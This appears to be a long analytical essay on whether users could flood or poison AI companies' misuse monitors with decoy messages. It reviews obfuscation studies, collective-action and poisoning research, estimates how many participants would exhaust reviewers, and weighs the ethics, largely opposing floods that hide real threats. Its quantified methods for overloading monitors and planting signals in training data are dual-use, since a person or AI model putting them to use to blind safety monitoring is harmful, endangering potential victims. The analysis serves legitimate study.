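An operator can also look for the people who send decoys instead of sorting their activity item by item. Zhang, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *A Utility-Preserving Obfuscation Approach for YouTube Recommendations*, tested this approach against De-Harpo, an extension they had built. De-Harpo plays extra videos in a background tab to mislead YouTube about the user's interests. It then replaces the distorted recommendations on the user's homepage with ones closer to what the user would otherwise have seen. It can do this because it can tell which videos the user chose, whereas YouTube receives them mixed with the decoys.

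The extension greatly changed what YouTube recommended. Zhang and colleagues measured the change in the topics of recommended videos on a scale where 0 is YouTube's ordinary randomness and 100 per cent is the difference between two randomly chosen users. When one video in five was a decoy, the recommendations for 936 real people's viewing histories changed by 87 per cent on this scale.

To see whether YouTube could catch De-Harpo's users, the researchers trained a detector on simulated viewers. Each simulated viewer watched 40 videos by following YouTube's "up next" suggestions. Of the 7,200 viewers in the test set, 360 (5 per cent) used De-Harpo. When decoys made up half of an obfuscated history, the detector had 99 per cent recall and 74 per cent precision.

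These figures imply that the detector caught about 356 of the 360 users and wrongly flagged about 125 of the other 6,840 viewers, a false positive rate of 1.8 per cent. The paper gives a false positive rate of 36 per cent, which matches neither this rate nor the share of flags that were wrong, which was 26 per cent.

Precision depends heavily on how many people obfuscate. The next table shows the precision calculated with Bayes' rule for 100,000 users, assuming that the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

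| Share of users who obfuscate | Obfuscating users flagged | Other users flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,829 | 5% |
| 1% | 990 | 1,813 | 35% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 1,739 | 74% |
| 50% | 49,500 | 915 | 98% |

An AI company that searched its whole user base for protesters would therefore face the base-rate problem that Axelsson described for intrusion detection. If 50,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users joined a campaign, a detector with these error rates would find nearly all of them. But it would also flag more than 16 million uninvolved users, so only about one flag in 330 would be correct. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about YouTube, where a false positive rate of 2 per cent would affect tens of millions of users.

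The company would do much better if it ran the decoy detector only on conversations that its monitor had already flagged. In the hypothetical flood, the first check flagged 200,000 decoys, about 100,000 ordinary false alarms and 90 real threats. Two-thirds of these conversations are decoys, so the base rate favours the company. A detector as accurate as the one in the De-Harpo test would remove 198,000 decoys and about 1,800 ordinary false alarms, which the company would also want removed.

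It would also remove one or two of the 90 real threats if it misjudged threats no more often than other messages. That is optimistic, since decoys resemble threats and a detector trained to recognise decoys would probably misjudge threats more often than anything else. The De-Harpo test is no guide here, because its simulated viewers had no reason to resemble obfuscating ones.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a second detector to pick out the individual decoy videos in an obfuscated history. When half the videos were decoys, it found 97 per cent of them with a precision of 84 per cent, so it also rejected about 18 per cent of the videos the user had really watched. The researchers took this as evidence that De-Harpo resists this kind of filtering. However, YouTube might lose little by ignoring a fifth of someone's viewing, and the same error rate would be unacceptable for a misuse monitor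 because it would miss a fifth of real threats.

All these error rates come from simulated viewers and detectors trained by the tool's developers. YouTube has more computing power and could draw on information beyond the list of videos, so it might well do better. But its real users are more varied than the simulated ones, which could make the task harder.

### AdNauseam and Google

In 2014, Howe, Nissenbaum and Mushon Zer-Aviv launched AdNauseam, a browser extension that sends decoys to the advertising industry. *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, by Howe and Nissenbaum, describes it in detail. The extension blocks trackers, hides adverts and saves copies of them for the user to look through. It also clicks on adverts in the background, and the user sets how likely it is to click on each one, from 0 to 100 per cent. By default, it leaves alone adverts on sites that commit to respecting requests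 not to track visitors.

The clicks should make the user's profile less accurate, since the user appears interested in everything. They should also make advertisers pay for clicks from people who never saw the advert, which could undermine trust in the business of tracking. Howe and Nissenbaum regard privacy as a collective good, like clean air, and hoped to make tracking data as a whole less valuable, whereas an ordinary ad blocker protects only the person who installs it.

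In January 2017 Google removed AdNauseam from the store for its Chrome browser. In a post published by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Howe complained that Google had also stopped people from installing or updating the extension by hand, and had locked them out of their saved data without warning. Google said that AdNauseam broke a rule requiring every extension to have a single purpose that is clear to users. In a later email, Google objected that it both blocked and hid content. Howe and Nissenbaum replied that most ad blockers do both and remain in the store, and that resisting surveillance by advertisers was a clear purpose. They suspected that Google objected because AdNauseam threatened its business, but they had no direct evidence of this.

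A ban does not show that the clicks worked, but MIT Technology Review tested them in 2021 with Nissenbaum's help. Input's *Use these privacy tools against Google's invasive ad profiling* reported that Google did not filter out most of the automatic clicks, and *The ad blocker that fights back* (2025) adds that Google billed advertisers for many of them. Input also reported Google's claim that it can spot false clicks. Both accounts are second-hand and give neither the number of clicks nor the way the magazine checked them. They therefore support only the modest conclusion that, at the time of the test, a large company with a financial reason to detect fake clicks apparently missed many of them.

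Even a click that Google counted may have done little to protect the user. Howe and Nissenbaum wrote in 2017 that a proper evaluation would need evidence that decoy clicks were registered and changed the resulting profile. The later test addressed only whether Google registered the clicks. Google also had mixed incentives to filter them, because advertisers pay for the clicks it misses, at least until they complain or take their money elsewhere. An AI company would itself be harmed by undetected decoys.

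AdNauseam's developers also recognised a conflict in their design, because the clicks are meant to be a visible protest but stop working as decoys once the operator notices them. Someone who sets AdNauseam to click on every advert protests conspicuously but is easy to identify, and an advertising network can then discard all of that person's clicks. At a low setting, the clicks are harder to recognise, but the protest is weaker and costs the industry less.

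### What carries over to AI monitoring

Good detection of decoys would harm a noise campaign more than it harms TrackMeNot or AdNauseam, because the decoys serve different purposes. If an advertising network discards all the clicks of an AdNauseam user, that user has escaped profiling and may be satisfied. A recognised decoy in a noise campaign achieves almost nothing, because it never reaches a reviewer.

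A filtering mistake, however, is more serious for an AI company than for a search engine or a video site. Google can misjudge half of a person's searches and still sell suitable adverts. An AI company that discards a real threat because it looks like a protest may fail to prevent an attack. It would have to set its filter cautiously, so more decoys would get through than in the most accurate results above.

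AI companies have some of the advantages that helped the classifiers in these experiments. They often hold a user's earlier conversations, and they could download any tool that a campaign distributed and study its output. They could also act against the tool's distribution or the accounts that use it, as Google did, without classifying each message. Decoys that one program writes for everyone are probably easier to recognise than decoys that people write themselves, although even the human callers to the VOICE hotline left logs that differed noticeably from genuine reports.

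The error rates do not carry over to chatbot monitoring, because a conversation gives a monitor much more to judge than a search of a few words or the lists of videos that the De-Harpo detector used. The experiments also date from 2010 to 2022, before current language models, which make it easy both to produce varied decoys and to read every flagged conversation. The results therefore cannot show whether these models have helped obfuscators or monitors more.

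Recognising automation would solve only part of the problem. The British health department could discard the bot responses to its vaping consultation, but many participants in a noise campaign would be real people using their own accounts. Even if the company could prove that a person typed a threat, it would not know whether that person meant it, and a user who plans real violence might also use automated tools.

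## How many participants a campaign needs and how many it gets

Real people with their own accounts are harder to filter out than a script, but someone has to recruit them. The number a campaign needs depends on its aim. A campaign to overload a running monitor must produce enough flags to fill the review capacity, however many other people use the service. A campaign to change a monitor that learns from users' data generally needs to supply a certain share of that data, so it needs more participants as the service grows.

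For overload, the spare review capacity in the invented flood gives the number directly:

participants needed = spare capacity / (decoys per person × share flagged × share of flagged decoys that reach reviewers)

The reviewers in that example could handle 319 more cases a day. If each participant sends five decoys a day and the first check flags 80 per cent of them, using up that capacity takes about 4,000 people when 2 per cent of flagged decoys reach reviewers, and about 80,000 when 0.1 per cent do. The smaller group would account for 0.02 per cent of the company's conversations. Its members would not need to share a goal, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time whatever the sender's motive.

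### A model of collective action

Research on the second aim goes by the name of algorithmic collective action. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out its basic model. A firm trains a classifier on data from a population, and each person contributes one record, which consists of features (such as the text of a résumé) and a label (such as a skill). Some of these people form a collective, which means that they all change their records according to one plan. The collective's size, α, is its share of the population. The firm therefore trains on a mixture:

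training data = α × (the collective's altered data) + (1 − α) × (ordinary data)

A collective may aim to plant a signal, which is a distinctive feature that members add to their records so that the classifier learns to connect it with a label they have chosen. For instance, freelancers on a job platform might all add the same harmless formatting quirk to their résumés so that the platform's software associates it with a sought-after skill. The collective's success, S(α), is the probability that the classifier gives the chosen label to a randomly selected ordinary record after someone adds the signal to it. The critical mass is the smallest share α that achieves a given level of success.

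If the members can change both features and labels, and the firm picks the best possible classifier for the data it sees, success is at least:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

The fraction (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary records for each altered one. The second term, ξ, is the probability that the signal appears in ordinary data by chance. The third, Δ, measures how much more likely some other label is than the collective's in ordinary data with the signal. It ranges from 0, when the collective's label is already at least as likely as any other, to 1, when another label is certain.

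Suppose the collective makes up 1 per cent of the population and Δ is 1, the worst case. If one ordinary record in 1,000 contains the signal, the formula guarantees a success rate of about 90 per cent. If one in 100 does, the guarantee falls to 1 per cent, because ordinary records with the signal are then about as common as altered ones. A small group can therefore succeed if few ordinary records contain its signal.

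The guarantee is weaker for real classifiers because they are not perfectly optimal. Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of their analysis in August 2024. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates the result with Δ replaced by ((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε measures how far the classifier is from the optimum. This expression equals Δ when ε is 0. Both versions of the result are lower bounds, so a collective may do better than they guarantee.

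### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theoretical model on 29,783 résumés from a large freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten computing skills each résumé showed. In each run they inserted an unusual character into some of the 25,000 training résumés. They then added the same character to the 4,783 test résumés and counted how often the language model predicted the skill they had chosen.

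Changing both the text and the label of well under 0.5 per cent of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés, was enough to control the model's output consistently. Changing only the text required about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the chosen label, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset, depending on how common the skill was. Even then, the model reliably included the chosen skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

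Two further results fit the theory. When the researchers gave random labels to some of the training data, which weakened the competing patterns, the text-only strategy worked much better. Training the model for longer also helped the collective, as expected if a classifier closer to the optimum learns a planted signal more easily.

The researchers acted as the collective themselves, so every "member" followed the plan exactly and nobody had to be persuaded. The platform also did not look for altered résumés. The experiment therefore measures how much influence a perfectly organised group would have over a firm that does not check its data for tampering.

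### What helps and hinders a collective

A collective would want to know its chances before its members took any risk, but the formula contains quantities that only the firm can observe. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) derives bounds that members can calculate by pooling their own records. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so quadrupling the membership halves the error. A collective that makes up the same share of a larger platform has more members and therefore gets a better estimate, so the paper concludes that large platforms may be more exposed.

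The guaranteed bound is conservative. In a simulation of a platform with a million car reviews, the bound was about 10 per cent of users, but just under 5 per cent were enough in most cases. When the aim was to break an existing association instead of creating a new one, the bound was again about 10 per cent, and about 3 per cent were enough. The method also assumes that the group's members resemble the platform's other users. Gauthier and colleagues note that a group campaigning against SUVs would probably own few of them, which would distort the group's estimates.

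Poor coordination hinders a collective. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members who misunderstood the instructions by, for example, using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong place. In some conditions, the success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to under 60. A collective of 0.25 per cent of the population in which a tenth of the members made mistakes was more successful than one of 0.5 per cent in which four-tenths made mistakes. The larger group still had more members who followed the plan (0.3 per cent of the population against 0.225), so the mistakes must have done active harm.

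A classifier learns a planted signal best when all participants do the same thing. But identical messages are also the easiest decoys to recognise and discard, as the keyword protests against the NSA illustrated, so instructions that suit one kind of campaign would undermine the other.

Several collectives may also act on the same system at once. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the formula to this case by subtracting a second penalty. The penalty grows with the size of the collectives that want a different label and with how often their data contains the same signal. In the earlier example with a 90 per cent guarantee, a second collective of equal size that used the same signal for a different label would eliminate the guarantee.

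The follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), also accounts for the help that groups give one another. Four equal collectives that together make up 8 per cent of the population count as one collective of 8 per cent if they plant the same label on the same signal. If their signals do not overlap, each counts as 2 per cent. If they plant different labels on the same signal, none has any guarantee of success.

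The researchers also simulated four collectives with a combined share of 40 per cent. When the groups were of similar size, their average guaranteed success was 97 per cent if they shared a target and close to zero if they had different targets. To check the theory, the researchers trained real classifiers on artificial data and on US census data. With decision-tree models, the collectives' success always met or exceeded the guaranteed level. With a simpler linear model, it fell below that level in 2 of 60 tests, both on artificial data that the model was poorly suited to represent.

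A privacy safeguard called differential privacy can also hinder a collective. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the result of a calculation. A firm can apply it in training by capping the influence of each record and adding random noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested this on résumés, handwritten digits, photographs and bank customers' records. Stronger privacy raised the critical mass in all four. It also made the firm's model less accurate, so the firm cannot block a large collective this way without harming its own product.

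The members of a collective may nevertheless want some of this protection. Solanki and colleagues sketch a cost model in which stronger privacy makes participants harder to identify but also makes it harder to mobilise enough people. The collective's total cost is lowest at an intermediate level of privacy. The constants in their example are arbitrary, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show which level is best.

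### Whether a monitor would learn from a protest

These results all assume that the participants' data enters training. If a company trains its monitor only on examples selected by its staff or written by another model, then α is 0 however many people protest. The fraction (1 − α)/α grows without limit as α approaches 0, so the guarantee disappears. The same applies to a reasoning model that judges conversations by written rules, unless the company retrains it on those conversations.

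A company that does train on real conversations still controls much of what the theory assumes the collective controls. It can exclude accounts that it suspects of taking part. The company or its reviewers also set the labels, whereas the most successful strategy in the résumé experiment required members to set the labels themselves. If reviewers correctly mark decoys as false alarms, later training may help the monitor recognise decoys, but it may also make the monitor more lenient towards real threats that resemble them. The theory does not predict which effect would be stronger.

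The size of the user base is another obstacle. If 50,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users joined a campaign and every user contributed equally to the training data, the collective would supply less than 0.006 per cent of it. To guarantee 90 per cent success in the worst case, the collective's signal could appear in no more than about six ordinary records per million. Reaching 0.5 per cent, the share at which the résumé strategy worked well, would take 4.5 million people.

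The share does not always matter, however. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that success in poisoning language models depended on the number of altered documents rather than their share of the training data. Their result concerns narrow hidden behaviours in models that train on the altered documents. The first obstacle therefore remains, because a protest can't alter a monitor if it never enters the monitor's training data.

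For people who object to scanning, overload is the more realistic of the two aims because it needs far fewer participants, can work even if they disagree, and does not depend on how the company trains its models.

### Why people might stay out

Needing few participants does not guarantee getting them. Hardt and colleagues end their paper with a simple model of recruitment, based on the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 theory of collective action. Joining costs each member c. A member gains S(α), the success of the collective, while someone who stays out still gets a fraction γ of that gain. A self-interested person joins only if:

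S(α) − c > γ × S(α), or equivalently S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose the burden of joining is 0.1 on a scale where complete success is worth 1. If outsiders get half the benefit, everyone has a reason to join once the collective reaches a success level of 0.2, and from then on it sustains itself. An organiser could pay early members until that point. If outsiders get 95 per cent of the benefit, the required success level is 2, which is impossible because the maximum is 1.

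A noise campaign is close to the worst case for recruiting participants. If it forced a company to stop scanning conversations, the scanning would stop for everyone, including people who had never sent a decoy. With γ equal to 1, a purely self-interested person has no reason to take part, however successful the campaign is. Early participants would also achieve very little, because reviewers can absorb the decoys until their spare capacity runs out.

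People do join protests, so the model leaves out some of their motives. Callers to the VOICE hotline seem to have enjoyed the joke, and others may value objecting publicly even if it changes nothing. An entertaining or automated campaign can also be easier to join. Hardt and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and did not test it on real people, so it gives a reason why turnout may be low but does not predict a number.

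### Turnout in earlier campaigns

The campaigns described earlier give a rough idea of turnout. Flagger, one of the browser extensions aimed at the NSA, had 2,000 users while the Snowden disclosures were front-page news. That is half the smaller requirement calculated above, although an extension can send far more than five decoys per person.

The VOICE hotline and Utah's complaint form each received more than 10,000 calls or reports, but one person could call or write repeatedly, so the number of participants may have been lower. Interest in VOICE also faded quickly, and a campaign against an AI company would have to last long enough to outpace the company's response.

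Stated support is a poor measure of how many people will take part. Nobody can tell how many people were ready to act from the shares of the Troll the NSA website or the angry posts of August 2025. Even if a survey found that most users objected to the scanning, it wouldn't show how many would risk their accounts to stop it.

Still, an overload campaign needs only a tiny share of users. If the invented company had as many users as ChatGPT, 80,000 participants would be about one in 11,000, and 4,000 would be about one in 225,000. A low percentage turnout therefore doesn't guarantee that a very large service is safe. Where turnout is concerned, the company's best protection is that the few people willing to act have to find one another, start at about the same time and keep going.

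### Risks to participants

Participants in a campaign against an AI company risk much more than most earlier protesters did. Someone who called VOICE about a flying saucer risked little. A chatbot user normally writes from an account, which often holds years of conversations or is needed for work, and a ban would cut off access to it. Because OpenAI's rules restrict threats as such, a participant could not count on winning an appeal by explaining that the threat was a protest.

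The Florida arrest suggests that a convincing decoy could also bring police to the sender's home. A protest participant might be able to point to the campaign's public instructions, but perhaps only after an arrest or a search. Participants who send obvious jokes face less of this risk, but their decoys are less likely to reach a reviewer.

A participant's risk of having a decoy read by a person depends on how many others take part. On the first day of the severe flood, the reviewers read about 478 decoys from 50,000 participants, so the risk is just under 1 per cent. If only 500 people join and their decoys pass the checks at the same rate, 40 decoys reach the reviewers, who have time to read them all, so the risk is about 8 per cent. The first people to join take the greatest risk for the least effect, which is another reason to wait for others. Having more participants doesn't protect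 them from automatic bans, because software can close 50,000 accounts as easily as 500.

### A game between users and a data collector

A company can also reduce participation by giving users less to protest about. *A Mean-Field Stackelberg Game Approach for Obfuscation Adoption in Empirical Risk Minimization* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) models this choice as a game. A data collector first promises a level of privacy protection, which it provides by adding noise to users' data or collecting it in less detail. The users see the promise and then decide whether to add noise of their own.

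Each user weighs three quantities. A is the benefit of an accurate service, which depends on everybody's data. P is the harm from a complete loss of privacy. C is the fixed effort of obfuscating, such as the time it takes to find and install a tool. If the collector promises nothing, a user with P below C never obfuscates, and a user with P above A + C always does.

Users in between do what the others do. Suppose that A is 5 and C is 1. A user with a privacy loss of 4 has no reason to obfuscate while everyone else sends accurate data, because they would lose more from ruining the service than they would gain in privacy. Once the others have ruined it anyway, they give up only 1 by obfuscating and save 4. Obfuscation can therefore spread quickly through a population that had seemed content.

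The game has three possible outcomes:

| Users' concern about privacy | Collector's choice | Users' response |
|---|---|---|
| Low (P below A + C) | Promises no protection | Send accurate data |
| High, and protection is not worth its cost to the collector | Promises no protection | Obfuscate as much as possible, which makes the data useless |
| High, and protection is worth its cost | Promises just enough protection | Send accurate data |

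In the first row, users with moderate concern could also end up obfuscating together. Pawlick and Zhu assume that these users settle on accurate data because they are all better off that way. Pawlick and Zhu consider the third outcome the best because the threat of obfuscation wins protection without anyone having to obfuscate.

The collector is more likely to offer protection when it values accurate data highly and when it has many users, because the noise then averages out. It is also more likely to do so when the cost of obfuscation is high, because a smaller concession is enough to keep users from obfuscating. In the paper's approximation, the collector must promise noise with a variance of 1 / ln(P / (P − C)). With P at 8, this is about 7.5 when C is 1 and about 3.5 when C is 2.

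The rapid spread depends on the formula used for users' preferences. In an earlier version, *A Stackelberg Game Perspective* (2016), Pawlick and Zhu used a different formula for the value of accuracy, and each user's best choice did not depend on what the others did. They compared that situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone acts in their own interest and all end up worse off. The 2017 version also lets a single user ruin the service for everyone by adding unlimited noise, which is unrealistic for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Neither version uses data on how real people behave, so the predicted sudden wave of obfuscation remains a theoretical possibility.

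The conclusion about protection holds in both versions but needs adjusting for AI monitoring. Users in the game obfuscate to protect their own data, so each benefits privately. A participant in a noise campaign gets no such benefit and may attract more scrutiny, so the threat of obfuscation is weaker than in the game. An AI company can also make obfuscation more burdensome by banning participants, whereas the collector in the game cannot change how burdensome it is. By the model's logic, a company that relies on bans can offer less privacy without provoking obfuscation.

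An offer of protection would have to be credible to users. The collector in the game cannot go back on its promise, and Pawlick and Zhu treat the announced level as a measurable guarantee. But an AI company that promised to scan fewer conversations or report fewer people would be asking users to trust a process they cannot see.

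## When flooding is legitimate protest and when monitoring is legitimate

*Obfuscation* (Brunton and Nissenbaum, 2015) bases its moral defence of the tactic on the unequal positions of those who collect data and those who supply it. The collector sets the terms, and it alone knows what it gathers, where the data goes and what decisions follow. People who can neither refuse nor inspect the collection can still make the data less reliable. The book borrows the phrase "weapons of the weak" from the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how peasants dragged their feet or feigned ignorance when they could not risk open revolt.

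### Who needs obfuscation

Brunton and Nissenbaum recommend obfuscation for the gaps that strong encryption, good laws and responsible companies often leave, but they do not think it is better than those protections. Companies profit from data, legislation is slow, and few people can live without a phone, a bank card or insurance. Their extract *The Fantasy of Opting Out* opens with an ordinary city dweller who is on camera in her hallway, in the lift and at the cash machine.

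Chatbot users have more choice than she does. They can stop using chatbots, or run a downloadable model on their own computers, where no company scans the conversation. But switching from ChatGPT to Claude does not avoid scanning, an employer or school may choose the service for them, and running a good model at home takes equipment and skill.

The book's argument from freedom, which draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, applies more directly. Pettit holds that people are free only if they are secure against arbitrary interference. Someone who can interfere at will dominates them even if he never does. On this view, something other than OpenAI's own judgement must limit whom it may refer to the police, even if it refers only two or three users a day.

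Neil Chilson objected in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) that the book treats political and commercial surveillance too much alike. "Targeted advertising is not targeted killing," he wrote. He found obfuscation easiest to justify against unwarranted government collection, where people have few other defences, and harder to justify against companies whose services benefit users and which markets and regulators already restrain. AI misuse monitoring falls between these cases, because a company does the scanning but the police may act on the result.

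In *Privacy's Trust Gap*, Richards and Hartzog call privacy through obfuscation second-best at most. They prefer rules and product design that ensure personal data is handled safely. Brunton and Nissenbaum would largely agree, but people the rules do not yet protect have to decide what to do in the meantime.

### Four objections

After a lecture on TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides searches among decoys, an audience member said she was deeply troubled by the praise of deceit. Kant would have agreed with her, since he thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for a victim. Brunton and Nissenbaum expect most people to accept a lie that prevents serious harm or resists coercion. They conclude that a legitimate aim is necessary to justify obfuscation, but not sufficient. A noise campaign would deceive a reviewer, and possibly a police officer, neither of whom designed the policy.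 Obvious jokes, like the UFO reports to VOICE, avoid this objection.

Critics also said that TrackMeNot's automatic searches wasted bandwidth and search engines' computing power. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that "waste" assumes an agreed standard of proper use, and that nobody complains when a person types a frivolous search by hand. Chilson thinks such a standard exists, because a resource's owner normally decides which uses are wasteful.

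The two sides disagree less when noise disables a system instead of merely using it. Brunton and Nissenbaum write that in such cases "the bar of justification is very high", and that the obfuscator must show convincingly that the target's practices are oppressive, domineering or clearly unfair. They would want TrackMeNot to send enough noise to prevent profiling, but not enough to shut down the search engine. A campaign to exhaust an AI company's reviewers aims at this kind of disruption, so their defence of private obfuscation does not automatically extend to it.

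The charge of free riding is that obfuscators use a service that other people support with their data. Brunton and Nissenbaum see no wrong if the tool is freely available and leaves everyone else no worse off. If only one of these conditions holds, they want further justification. Chilson replies that they overlook what would happen if everyone obfuscated, since a service that nobody supports may disappear. A noise campaign meets the first condition more easily than the second. Anyone can send a decoy, but other people may be worse off if reviewers fall behind or the company responds by banning more accounts.

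Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that spoiling a dataset is wrong only if there is an ethical reason to keep it accurate. In their example of a public health database, obfuscators would have to justify reducing a benefit to everyone. They also suggest that society may be less tolerant of obfuscation against airport security, because the data is supposed to protect travellers. There is a similar reason to keep a queue of possible threats to life accurate.

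Even so, they do not think a public benefit settles the matter. They cite the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who warned after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that when a society trades liberty for security, some groups may lose most of the liberty while others gain most of the security. Chatbot monitoring probably falls hardest on people who write about violence for work or in distress, while the people a referral protects may never have used the service.

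### Whether flooding is civil disobedience

Protesters sometimes answer such objections by appealing to civil disobedience. Delmas (2018), in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?*, summarises the philosopher John Rawls's standard account. Civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. Those who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows their general respect for the law.

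A noise campaign meets some of these conditions more easily than others. It can publish its aims and instructions, but a decoy that passes for a real threat hides its purpose from whoever reads it. Merely breaking a company's terms of service may not be illegal, but making a convincing mock threat may be a crime. Traditional theories also often exclude protests against companies. In *The Coming Swarm*, Sauter (2014) argues that a theory of online protest has to include them because companies govern so much of the internet through code and contracts.

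Martin Luther King Jr. wanted people to break unjust laws "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". By that standard, a participant who writes from a long-held account and accepts its closure has a better claim to civil disobedience than one who uses a throwaway account. Sauter, drawing on the theorists David Lefkowitz and William Smith, adds that a state may penalize protesters with, for example, a token fine or a brief stay in jail, but that harsh punishment violates their right to political participation. If the idea extends to companies, a short suspension is easier to defend than the permanent loss of years of conversations.

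The philosophers Kimberley Brownlee and Robin Celikates define civil disobedience more broadly and do not require it to be public or nonviolent. Celikates counts some online attacks by the hacker collective Anonymous as civil disobedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* notes that some thinkers also question whether civil disobedience has to be serious. Dropping that requirement would make it easier to count a campaign of jokes about aliens.

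Delmas and William Scheuerman think this stretches the concept too far. Delmas also rejects Rawls's standard account for online protest, because it assumes a nearly just society with a legitimate government, and she finds no comparable legitimacy in how companies and states run the internet. She instead proposes several categories of electronic resistance, including guerrilla communication, which subverts official messages through parody or disruption. When harmless, it needs only some political or artistic value to be justified. The prank calls to the VOICE hotline resemble this category in style, but they kept crime victims waiting, so they would need a stronger justification.

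### Speech or coercion

The closest precedent for a deliberate overload is the distributed denial-of-service action, in which many computers send a website so many requests that it slows down or stops responding. Sauter regards some of these actions as political speech. She argues that an interruption draws attention to people the news media ignore, and that even a blank page can convey a message. She relies on Lefkowitz's argument that the right to political participation includes a right to non-coercive civil disobedience, even for a mistaken cause, and that other citizens have to bear some of the burden.

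Oxblood Ruffin of the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow took the opposite view. HuffPost's *More About Electronic Disturbance Theater* quotes him calling such actions "illegal, unethical, and uncivil" and a violation of free expression and assembly. Himma, in *Hacking as Politically Motivated Civil Disobedience*, is more concerned with the damage. Shutting down a large commercial site can cost millions of dollars and deprive people of their livelihoods, and much of society often rejects the protesters' moral view. He presumes such attacks are wrong because they harm innocent people. He adds that a state may still have good reasons not to punish a wrongful protest.

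Sauter's examples show why the target matters. Blocking a coffee chain's home page hardly affects its business, because customers don't get their morning coffee there. But in 1997, a campaign to remove a Basque publication from the internet disabled the small provider that hosted it, and more than 13,000 subscribers lost access to their websites and email. An AI company's review queue is more like that provider than the home page, because disrupting it stops work that other people may depend on.

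In 2006, an appeal court in Frankfurt ruled that an online protest against Lufthansa was not coercion, overturning a 2005 ruling that had fined the main organiser. About 13,000 people had blockaded the airline's website during its shareholders' meeting on 20 June 2001 to protest its role in deporting asylum seekers. According to EDRi's *Frankfurt Appellate Court says online demonstration is not coercion* (2006), the organisers had tried to register the blockade with the authorities like an ordinary demonstration. Lufthansa rented extra bandwidth and mostly kept the site running.

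*Internet Demonstration Does Not Constitute Violence* (Fuchs, 2006) summarises the appeal court's reasons, which are more useful here than the result. The court found that clicking a mouse was not physical force against anyone, and that the blockade was limited in time and aimed to influence public opinion. Nor was the blockade legally a threat, because the organiser had not made ending it conditional on Lufthansa withdrawing from deportations. Germany widened its computer sabotage offence in 2007, so the decision does not establish that a similar blockade would be lawful there now.

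By this reasoning, a one-day protest like Jam Echelon Day looks like a demonstration. A campaign that floods reviewers until the company stops scanning looks much more like coercion, because it tries to remove the company's choice rather than persuade the company or the public. Such a campaign would also fall outside the right Lefkowitz defends.

### How surveillance affects lawful reading

The case for resisting surveillance is stronger if surveillance deters people from lawful activity, which researchers call a chilling effect. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He compared the level and trend of views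 before and after June 2013, when the press began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures.

Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the comparison, and a rising trend turned into a declining one. Reading an encyclopaedia article about a car bomb is legal and usually innocent, so much of the lost reading was probably legitimate. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern when they compared 282 Google search terms across 11 countries. People searched less for terms they believed might get them into trouble with the US government.

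Neither study could randomly assign people to learn about the surveillance. Other news may have changed readers' interest in terrorism at about the same time, and page views don't show who stayed away or why. The disclosures concerned secret government surveillance, while AI companies announce at least the outlines of their monitoring. The Wikipedia figures don't show whether chatbot users would react less strongly for that reason, or more strongly because they confide more in a chatbot than in an encyclopaedia.

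The NSA's programmes were officially meant to find terrorists and other foreign threats, but the articles that lost readers were about terrorism as a public issue. Monitoring for a narrow purpose can therefore still have a chilling effect if people cannot tell which innocent behaviour might attract attention.

### Planned violence and political speech

Suppose that an AI company searches only for signs that a user plans to kill or injure someone, and reports a user only when reviewers find a credible and imminent danger. A flood would then endanger the possible victims, who have no part in the dispute and no way to protect themselves. In the severe version of the invented flood, 71 real threats a day went unread, or about one for every 700 participants. Many threats never lead to violence, but it is hard to believe that Lefkowitz's duty to bear the costs of other people's protest extends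 to this risk.

Participants who planned to stop before the queue overflowed would not know when to stop, because the companies do not publish their review capacity. This secrecy gives participants a reason to protest, but it also prevents them from judging whether the protest is safe.

Users would still have a serious complaint, because they did not choose the threshold for referrals, cannot check how often reviewers make mistakes, and may face armed police if a reviewer misreads a conversation. This supports demanding disclosure and a fair hearing more than it supports disabling the search. Brunton and Nissenbaum also expect obfuscators to look for less morally objectionable means, and chatbot users in a democracy can complain publicly, stop using the service, go to a regulator or sue.

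The case for monitoring could weaken if it rarely identified real danger and often harmed innocent people. OpenAI has published the number of its referrals but not their outcomes, so this can't be ruled out from public evidence. Flooding would be a poor way to find out, because it would make the monitoring less accurate.

Now suppose the company searches for criticism of the government and passes the names of critics to the authorities. No potential victim depends on prompt review of these conversations, and a delay protects people from persecution. The search gives officials the arbitrary power that Pettit describes, and critics may have no safe way to object. Flooding it could meet even Brunton and Nissenbaum's high standard. Participants could send sincere political opinions instead of invented threats, which would remove most of the objection about dishonesty.

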